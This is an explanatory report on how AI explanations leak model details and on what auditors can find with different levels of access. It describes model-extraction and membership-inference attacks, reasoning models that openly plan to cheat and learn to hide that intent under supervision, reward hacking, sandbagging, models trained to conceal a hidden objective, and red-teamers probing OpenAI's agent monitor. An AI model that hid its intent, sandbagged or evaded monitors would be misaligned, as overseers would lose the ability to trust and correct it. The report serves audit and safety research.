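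Not every counterfactual is useful. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives the example of a 33-year-old woman whom a model classified as earning $50,000 a year or less. According to one counterfactual, the model would have put her in the higher income group if she had a doctorate, had $33,703 in capital gains and worked one hour less a week.

### What one letter reveals about a score

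Suppose the bank's refusal letter lists the effect of every input on the applicant's score.

| Fact | Her figure | Effect on her score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | −60 | −30 |
| Monthly income, in thousands of euros | 2.5 | +100 | +40 |
| Years with the bank | 6 | +30 | +5 |

She can fill in the last column, which the letter leaves out, by dividing each effect by her own figure. The effects add up to 70, so if the letter gives her total score as 570, everyone must start from 500 points. She can then work out anybody's score. She would have learned less if one of her figures had been zero, because someone with no missed payments can't tell how many points one would take off. A letter that names only the main reason for refusal reveals no exact weights.

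*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied a similar explanation, the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so one query reveals them all. A copier who sees only the model's outputs needs about one query per weight.

They also proved a result for neural networks with a single hidden layer. Each of the h hidden units adds up the d inputs using its own weights, and passes the total on only if it is positive. While the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear score, so its gradient is constant. When the input crosses the point where a unit switches on, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution. For example, if the gradient goes from (2, 1) to (5, 1), the unit contributes (3, 0). The copier searches along a straight line through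 the possible inputs and finds each jump by repeatedly halving an interval. It then uses about 2h more queries to determine on which side of each jump the unit is active.

If no hidden unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', this method very probably recovers an exact equivalent of the network in O(h log h) queries, where h is the number of hidden units. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than h and doesn't depend on d, the number of inputs. With plain answers, it must grow at least in proportion to d × h.

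In experiments on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, 10 gradients were about as useful for copying the model as 1,000 plain answers. For two much larger image classifiers, each gradient replaced only about 10 plain answers. SmoothGrad, a technique that makes explanations clearer by averaging the gradient over slightly altered versions of the image, gave practically no protection against copying.

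These results are a good reason not to return raw gradients to anonymous customers, but they do little to justify refusing applicants an explanation, because one line about missed payments contains far less information than a gradient. Milli and colleagues describe the explanation service they attacked as hypothetical.

### Counterfactuals and the edge of approval

A counterfactual explanation reveals a point on the boundary between rejection and approval. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose weighted sum of two facts reaches a cut-off, and tells an applicant at (0, 0) that the nearest approved point is (3, 4). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the weights must be in the ratio 3 to 4. With weights of 3 and 4, the cut-off is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, so this one explanation reveals the whole rule. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*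 (2026) analyses when a few such queries are enough to recover a linear model exactly.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on small neural networks, whose boundaries are more complicated. Their copier submitted records, received a decision and one counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on both. The table shows how often the copy made the same decision as the original.

| What the original predicts | Copy from plain answers | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals |
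|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 81% (8,059 queries) | 92% | 94–95% |
| Reoffending within two years | 71–85% (1,192 queries) | 90–91% | 92–94% |
| Credit card default | 89% (4,948 queries) | 98% | 98–99% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of counterfactuals. Two copies of the reoffending model were trained on the same 1,192 plain answers. One matched 71 percent of the model's decisions, and the other matched 85 percent because the copier tried several designs and kept the best. Better training might have improved the other plain copies too. The copier also had records similar to the original model's training data. With random inputs instead, the counterfactual copy's agreement with the income model fell to about 85 percent, which was still higher than the plain copy's.

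Offering several different counterfactuals makes copying even easier, but applicants want several so they can choose the change that suits them best. A copier who needs only 250 queries is also hard to spot, especially if she spreads them over several accounts. A lender that explains only decisions on real applications is safer, but 250 refused applicants could pool their letters, much as campaigners pooled data to reconstruct SCHUFA's old score.

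### Later attacks and defences

It is hard to tell how much an explanation adds to an attack, because researchers often improve other parts of the attack at the same time. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks one earlier attack into its parts to find out. That attack used two popular explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, to choose its queries. SHAP gives each input a share of the result. LIME fits a simple model around a single case and sorts numbers into ranges, such as an income between €1,800 and €2,600.

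Across six datasets and five kinds of model, knowing which inputs mattered most gave copiers no consistent advantage. Knowing the end points of LIME's ranges did help, raising the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME sets these end points at the quartiles of its background data, the values that divide the records into four equal groups, so they reveal nothing about the model and a copier with similar records can calculate them herself. Magara and colleagues built an attack that does this and uses no explanations. On models with continuous inputs such as income, it beat the earlier attack by 7 points. The copier still needs suitable records, answers that include probabilities, and knowledge of the type of model. Withholding the ranges would do little to hinder a copier who has all three, and it would deprive honest users of some detail.

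In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

| Defence | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly altering the explanation | Changed the accuracy of copies by at most 0.65 percentage points | Copying |
| Adding privacy noise to counterfactuals | Brought copying down towards the level without counterfactuals | Copying with explanations that attackers work out themselves |
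| Clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations | Cut leakage about training records by 46.5 to 95 percent, for an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3 percent | Copying, which the study did not test |
| Adding noise only to the probabilities | Attacks on training records through explanations still worked well | The explanations |

An operator therefore has to decide what to protect before choosing a defence. A bank worried about its borrowers' privacy gains nothing from a defence that only makes its model harder to copy.

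### Who was in the training data

An explanation can reveal private information about people other than the one who receives it. If a lender trained a model only on customers in debt counselling, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had been in debt counselling. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether an attacker who already has someone's record can tell if the model was trained on it. Half the records in the test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

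Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from its training records. Small changes to those records therefore barely change the model's output, so their gradients are small, and the attacker can treat a large gradient as a sign that a record was not used in training. The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and Texas hospital stays with 6,170, both of which the models had partly memorised. On the hospital stays, the model was right 98 percent of the time on training records and 52 percent on new ones. The attack failed on images and did no better than guessing on census records, where the model was right 85 percent of the time on both training and new records.

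SmoothGrad stopped this attack, although it did nothing to stop copying. LIME stopped it too, but the evidence is weaker. LIME is so slow that Shokri and colleagues tested it on smaller training sets, and at that size the ordinary gradient attack on the shopping records also failed. They suspect that both methods leak little partly because they rely on unrealistic, artificial inputs, which may also make them describe the model badly.

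If the developer explains a result by showing the training records that influenced it most, far more information leaks. A training record often strongly influences the model's result for that record, so an attacker who submits one may get it back in the explanation. Shokri and colleagues measured how often this happened with models trained on 2,000 records.

| Training records | Share of the dataset | Revealed if the explanation shows 1 record | If it shows 5 | If it shows 10 |
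|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients, all | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Patients aged under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| Census records, all | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| People aged under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Small groups were often, but not always, easier to expose. The figures for the smallest groups rest on very few people, since 0.2 percent of 2,000 is four children. Shokri and colleagues call the findings preliminary but troubling, because explanations are partly meant to protect minorities from biased decisions. A bank can avoid the problem by explaining a refusal without showing anyone else's file.

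The explanation can also reveal the applicant's private data. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who submitted their own data to commercial services, learned how the SHAP values related to the inputs, and then used another customer's explanation to infer her private data. A bank should therefore protect its refusal letters as carefully as it protects the applications.

### Models that anyone can read

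Some models are simple enough for people to read in full. Aïvodji and colleagues include rule lists, decision trees and scoring systems among them. If the bank uses a table of points, the natural way to explain a refusal is to quote the lines of the table that applied, and a few letters to different applicants reveal the rest. If it uses a decision tree with eight end points, eight letters, one for each end point, reveal the whole tree.

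Fully explaining every decision from such a model amounts to publishing the model. The bank may as well publish the table, much as SCHUFA did with its twelve criteria, so that applicants who don't know anyone else with a letter get the same information as those who do.

### A language model's written reasoning

Nobody can read a large language model the way they can read a scoring table, but some models write out their reasoning in ordinary language. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a model-generated summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning as reasons for this decision, but does not say how much each one counted.

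OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs that, for example, a model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model hasn't learned to make its reasoning look acceptable, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow its content rules or please users. That meant the raw reasoning might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see.

Later research supports the worry about training. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often openly said they meant to cheat on a task, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag this. When developers applied strong supervision to the reasoning itself, models could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating. If the public could read raw reasoning, complaints might push developers to clean it up, which would ruin its value as evidence. That is a fair reason to hide it from the public, but not from outside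 evaluators.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Later that year, METR also relied partly on reasoning to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and answers. Evaluators need the raw reasoning text because a summary could omit the one sentence in which the model planned to cheat.

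OpenAI's competitive reason for hiding raw reasoning is plausible because that reasoning could help rivals with distillation. It would give them the intermediate steps that their own models would otherwise have to find from the final answers. Image recognition offers a rough parallel. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, training a copy on explanations as well as answers raised its accuracy by up to 9 points on a harder set of pictures, but by less than 2 on easier ones. Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on attacks that use language models' explanations, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's secrecy slows its rivals, who can still train on the final answers.

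Developers that release their weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, can't make this choice, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes.

### Explanations chosen to mislead

Explanations may help people copy a model while doing little for applicants if operators can choose explanations that hide the truth. Suppose an applicant scores 560 and needs 600. The model took off 60 points for two missed payments and 50 for a foreign-sounding name, so removing either deduction would have let her pass. The bank can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she had paid on time, without disclosing the deduction for her name.

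Operators can also deceive people more directly. Aïvodji and colleagues describe how a dishonest developer could produce simple models that closely imitate an unfair model's decisions but look fairer, and present them as explanations. Shokri and colleagues cite research showing that a developer can detect the artificial queries LIME sends and make a biased model appear fair during an audit.

Even so, people can check an explanation, which they can't do with a bare refusal. If the bank has to list every effect on the score, leaving out the name would keep the points from adding up. The bank could add those 50 points to the deduction for missed payments, but then two applicants who compared letters would see different deductions for the same missed payment. In a linear score, that means at least one letter is false. A vaguer letter would make it harder for a rival to recover the weights, but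 easier for the bank to mislead applicants.

Explanations are harder to check when the model is complicated, because a missed payment may count against two people by different amounts. An applicant can still test a counterfactual by making the change and applying again, but she can't tell whether the bank left out a worse reason. Written reasoning can also be incomplete, and METR can't tell from the cheating it caught how much it missed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* is somewhat reassuring, since it is harder for a model to write a deliberately false account if it can't easily control its reasoning. A lender with a complicated model should give applicants counterfactuals they can act on, and let an auditor compare a sample of its letters with the model.

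## What auditors can find with deeper access

To compare a bank's refusal letters with its model, an auditor needs the model itself and probably some of the bank's records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries will miss many faults. At the time, outside audits of the leading language models consisted almost entirely of sending queries.

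### Questions for each kind of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The questions below are examples of what each one adds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question she can answer | Why she could not answer it with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input she chooses | Does the score fall if only the applicant's sex changes? | With only a process description, she has to take the bank's word for it |
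| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as probabilities | How close did a chatbot come to obeying a dangerous request? | A narrow refusal and a firm one can read the same |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the numbers inside a model as it works) and the ability to retrain it | Does the model register a user's politics at all? | Queries can only produce examples of how it treats different users |
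| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents and internal test results | Did the developer know about a fault before release? | The weights contain no record of what the staff knew |

Access to a model's output probabilities helps auditors most with rare faults. Suppose a chatbot obeys a certain dangerous request 0.5 percent of the time. An auditor who tries the request 100 times has a 61 percent chance of seeing only refusals. She needs just one query if the first word of the answer determines whether the chatbot obeys and she can see that word's probability.

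The question about politics comes from Casper and colleagues. An auditor worried that a model panders to its users can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, but she can't test every possible conversation. With white-box access, she can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has nothing to base its pandering on, though the classifier may just be too weak. Success proves little, because a model can represent a user's politics without pandering to them.

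White-box access also lets an auditor look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. The auditor trains the model further on a few examples and checks whether the abilities return.

Outside-the-box information is a separate kind of access rather than a level above white-box access, because someone with every document but no model can't run any tests. It is most useful for tracing a fault to its source. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

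The people with the deepest access usually work for the developer. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have either of the two, and independent researchers have black-box access.

### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it as separate choices. They combine these into three access levels for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with each level including everything in the one before.

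| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training; raw reasoning; filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, how well the filters work, brief assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Probabilities, control over how the model picks words, retraining on the evaluator's own data | How the developer ran its internal tests, and which tools and settings the model uses | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
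| AL3 | All activations, retraining towards any goal, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. The last column is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they accept that others may read the Code differently. They also warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, doesn't guarantee compliance. Because the Code defines best practice partly by what providers accept, developers could keep the standard low by all giving little access.

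Developers had not given evaluators enough time to meet even the lowest level of access. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by querying the model, even for someone who has read the whole training set. They do allow for limited substitution. An evaluator who can see probabilities needs fewer samples, which partly makes up for a short deadline. But an evaluator with only a week will hardly get through a long internal report.

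The labels can mislead because researchers define them differently. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues allow some of it at the grey-box level. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors could do, since readers learn little from "grey-box" alone.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An evaluator can test one model thoroughly and still know little about the company that developed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions about a developer.

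| Level | Typical length and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews, records of computing use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
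| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. At both levels, auditors have to rule out secret training runs by accounting for how the company uses its computing power, and nobody yet knows how to do this well. AAL-3 also requires automated monitoring that detects when a model or its settings have changed. AAL-4 has to work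 against a company that is actively cheating, so auditors would need several independent teams and hardware that proves what it has run. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

Higher levels of access are meant to prevent errors such as "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one. For example, someone who audited only SCHUFA's published twelve-factor score would have learned nothing about its mortgage score.

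Auditors also have to see how a company works from day to day. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. In March 2026, METR piloted the first embedded assessment, in which evaluators work on site or connect remotely, much as employees do.

These levels are based on expert judgement and on practice in other industries. They are sensible, but neither group of researchers measured how much more an auditor finds at a higher level.

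### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, using small neural networks called probes as auditors. They gave each probe the information an auditor would see, trained it on labelled examples to reach a verdict, and tested it on new examples.

The experiment varied three resources. The first was access. A neural network works in layers, each passing its numbers to the next, and access was how far into the audited model's layers the probe could read, starting from the layer nearest the output. The second was data, measured as the number of queries or conversations, and the third was computing power, measured as the size of the probe. The experiment included 64 runs of every combination.

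| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of weights) |
| Access, least to most | Yes or no; raw score; three internal layers | Yes or no; raw score; three internal layers | Reply text; word probabilities; six internal layers |
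| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Extra access improved estimates of fairness gaps only slightly. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them.

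In the invented example, the bank approves 86 percent of Group A and 74 percent of Group B, a gap of 12 percentage points. An auditor who tests 50 typical applicants from each group gets an estimate with a standard error of about 8 points, two thirds of the gap. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to 0.8 points. Because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, reading the weights would mainly save the auditor queries.

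To find out how many people in Group B the bank wrongly refused, the auditor would also need evidence about repayment, which is outside-the-box information that the study didn't test.

Goyal and colleagues scored the other two tasks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75.

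In the manipulation task, the dishonest developer replaced the input with a similar one that got the opposite prediction. A bank could do the same by answering a query about a woman it refused with the result for a similar man it would approve. Probes that saw only the yes or no stayed at 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because a "yes" taken from someone else's result looks the same as any other.

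The raw score added 0.08 on average, and the layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried traces of the input the developer had actually used. This brought the result with full access to about 0.69, averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, which is well above chance but too low to prove anyone's guilt.

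For lies, the first internal layer made most of the difference. These are averages over the four language models, using the largest probes.

| What the probe sees | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities as well | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All six layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, a probe with 100 conversations and one internal layer scored higher than a probe with 3,000 conversations and no layers (0.92 versus 0.90), but the gap varied widely by model. The probe with the layer scored much higher on Qwen (0.98 versus 0.88) and slightly higher on Llama. The two were level on Gemma, and the probe with more conversations did better on Mistral (0.88 versus 0.85). A rule about access based on the Qwen results would overstate how much one layer helps auditors of Mistral.

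### Lies of a new kind

All the lies in that table came from one setting, in which a user asked whether a statement was true and hidden instructions had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on lies that arose in other ways. In one setting, models denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, models under pressure chose an answer they wouldn't normally choose.

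With full access and all the data, the probe's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the wrongly chosen answers, the probe did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), and it had scored higher on both with only the text and word probabilities. But on Qwen, full access raised the score for denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87.

The probes had probably learned partly to recognise a model that had been told to lie, which is easier than recognising a lie. Using more layers gave them more ways to learn the wrong thing. An auditor who saw only the 0.99 score would trust her detector far too much.

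### Searching for a planted secret

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game that came closer to a real investigation. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, but the team that could only query the model through an API did not.

This is the best-known evidence for deep access, but only one team worked without it, and another team might have done better under the same limits. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which helped more, even though a developer could grant access to either without the other.

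Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. A language model acting as investigator could chat with each model and use an extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. They used a second model to write many varied prompts and collected the answers, without reading the audited model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40 to 47 percent on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered success by nearly 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

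Often the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. One tool showed that a model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue because the model had learned to fake solutions by writing in the expected test answers, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. Another tool pushed models towards honesty, but it made them report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator succeeded only 22 percent of the time with that tool.

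An auditor could need special access from the developer even for a black-box test. The best tools made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message or finish an answer that the investigator had begun, and a chat window allows none of these.

How researchers build a test model also affects how well auditors do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a test model described its planted bias and how often black-box audits succeeded. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the model readily described its bias.

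In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested auditors on a harder problem, detecting models that hide an ability during a test (sandbagging). One team trained some models to sandbag and gave harmless models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to cause false alarms. The auditors misjudged most of the models, first with queries and activations and again after they could retrain them. Retraining was still the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked answer restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But some harmless models improved too, so the auditors couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging.

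An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because she can retrain every model and then test what it can do, whether or not it was hiding anything.

### Is more access always better?

Extra access can hurt an auditor in practice, even though she could in principle ignore what she doesn't need. She may trust a detector that has learned to detect the wrong thing, or spend her limited time on a noisy tool. Both happened in these experiments. These problems are good reasons to test auditing tools on unfamiliar cases, but weak reasons for a developer to refuse access, because the developer can't know beforehand which evidence will matter.

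The diminishing returns that Goyal and colleagues found also apply only to giving probes access to more layers. For detecting lies, probes that saw one layer did nearly as well as probes that saw six. The study didn't test retraining a model or reading its training data, so a developer can't conclude from it that retraining is unnecessary. Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that retraining can reveal abilities that prompting misses.

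Simulated audits are most convincing where the reason for a result doesn't depend on the model's size. A fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, whether the model is a five-input classifier or a bank's real system, so the finding that data matter more than access probably holds for lenders. The lie detectors are much further from real use. They learned from conversations that researchers had already labelled as honest or deceptive, and an auditor investigating a new model will rarely have many confirmed lies from it. But she can do things a probe can't, such as ask a follow-up question or interview the engineer who ran the test. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a minimum for what auditors could achieve with the same resources.

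Other limits may matter more than the number of layers. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Another month, or the freedom to add questions, might well have taught them more than access to activations.

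An auditor should therefore request the access she needs to check a specific claim. To measure a lender's approval gap, she needs many queries and a realistic sample of applicants. If she suspects that the lender is faking its answers, she needs some way to see the model run, and if she suspects a hidden ability, she should ask to retrain the model. Developers could reasonably refuse access that is irrelevant to the claim, because each extra kind of access gives them more to protect from leaks.

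## What audit access can leak, and how it is contained

Each extra kind of access gives an auditor something she could leak, misuse or lose to a thief. Harm could occur in four main ways.

| Route | How it could happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Someone with the model file copies or publishes it | Documented for other outside recipients, not for auditors |
| Leaked weaknesses | Attackers get an evaluator's list of working jailbreaks or gaps in monitoring | Feared; evaluators do hold such lists |
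| Misuse of a less restricted model | Someone uses a version that never refuses to plan a cyberattack | Feared; a thief has used an evaluator's key, but only to run public models |
| Know-how carried to a rival | An evaluator who has seen two companies' methods lets something slip | Feared |

The known leaks of weights came from business and research sharing. In January 2024, a model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral. Reports suggested that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies, and that an employee of one of them leaked it. Meta meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish treat both cases as warnings about audits, but acknowledge that neither involved an auditor. The comparison is fair if the developer sends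 auditors the weights, but is much less relevant to auditors who never hold a copy.

METR, which has assessed several leading developers, described two security incidents at its own organization in *Update on Security at METR* (2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer through a web app written largely by AI. A bug in the app disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR failed to notice partly because its own tests use so many credits.

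The stolen key worked only on public models, because this researcher had no sensitive access. Other METR credentials give access to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. The same mistake with one of those credentials could have given a criminal a much more dangerous tool.

In May, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer let anyone who could exploit it access unpublished test data. The database included sensitive model output that METR had put there by accident. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. Attackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

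Evaluators also learn about developers' defences. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done similar work at Anthropic. Fixing such weaknesses promptly is also a safeguard, because a list of them is much less useful to attackers once they are fixed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production system, though METR has not verified this.

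Know-how is the hardest thing to contain because people carry it in their heads. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on what they learned. METR received non-public information from four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Charnock and colleagues also count damage to a developer's reputation among the risks, if an evaluator's findings about a model become public. This should not count against access, because part of an audit's purpose is to embarrass a developer whose model is shown to behave dangerously.

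### What each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it costs | Limits with large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Copying the weights | Staff time to build and supervise the interface | Detailed outputs can still reveal parts of the design |
| Secure enclave | Reading the weights, even for someone who controls the computer | Special hardware and more complicated operation | Still too slow or cumbersome for some large computations |
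| On-site reading | Taking away large files | A secure room, travel and slower work | The room needs a link to enough computing power |
| Confidentiality agreement | Nothing physically; it deters talk through penalties | Auditors may have to keep quiet about matters of public interest | It can't bring back a leaked file |
| Least-privilege account | Access to anything outside the auditor's task | She has to ask before following an unexpected lead | None in particular |

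With structured access, an auditor could use the developer's interface to inspect a model's activations or retrain the model on her own examples, without receiving the weights. She then has to rely on the interface returning accurate results about what the model did.

A secure enclave can reduce that dependence. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the administrator can't read it. The developer would load the weights and the auditor would load her tests. The hardware would then sign a record of the software it was running, which both sides could check, and release only the agreed results. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) proposes audits that hide the weights from the auditor. It was written for Tinfoil, a vendor with an interest in the idea.

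Anthropic and the security firm Irregular have published design principles for using such hardware to protect weights while a model answers queries. An auditor looking for hidden abilities may also need to retrain the model, which takes more computation than answering queries. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. They also say that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

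On-site reading is simpler. Volkov and colleagues recommend rooms like those intelligence agencies use, where visitors hand over their phones and guards stop them from carrying out papers or drives. A less strict option is a locked-down laptop with no working USB port or printer connection. Both let an auditor see a great deal but make copying very slow.

On-site reading protects weights far better than know-how. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A screen filled with 5,000 hexadecimal digits shows 2,500 bytes, so a spy with a hidden camera would need 56 million photographs to copy the model. But the same spy could remember one sentence about which training experiment had worked. Volkov and colleagues say they don't know whether working on site would slow an auditor by 20 percent or by a factor of ten.

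Least-privilege accounts give people only the access their task requires, and can expire automatically. In *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR says that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and that everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Such limits seem to have worked in the March theft, when the attacker reached only what one researcher could reach. They don't protect sensitive data filed in the wrong place, as the May incident showed.

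Confidentiality rules can also deprive the public of expert knowledge. Under METR's policy, staff should not use non-public information to comment on developers. Except in official communications, for example, they should avoid saying that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. The rule is reasonable, since such a remark could reveal what several companies' unreleased models can do, but it also means that the people best placed to correct a false rumour usually can't do so.

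Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. They infer that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the risks, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That inference is weak, since companies volunteer for the access they are comfortable giving, and the dispute is about deeper access.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

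METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, shows that an evaluator can see a great deal, though little of it may reach the public. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

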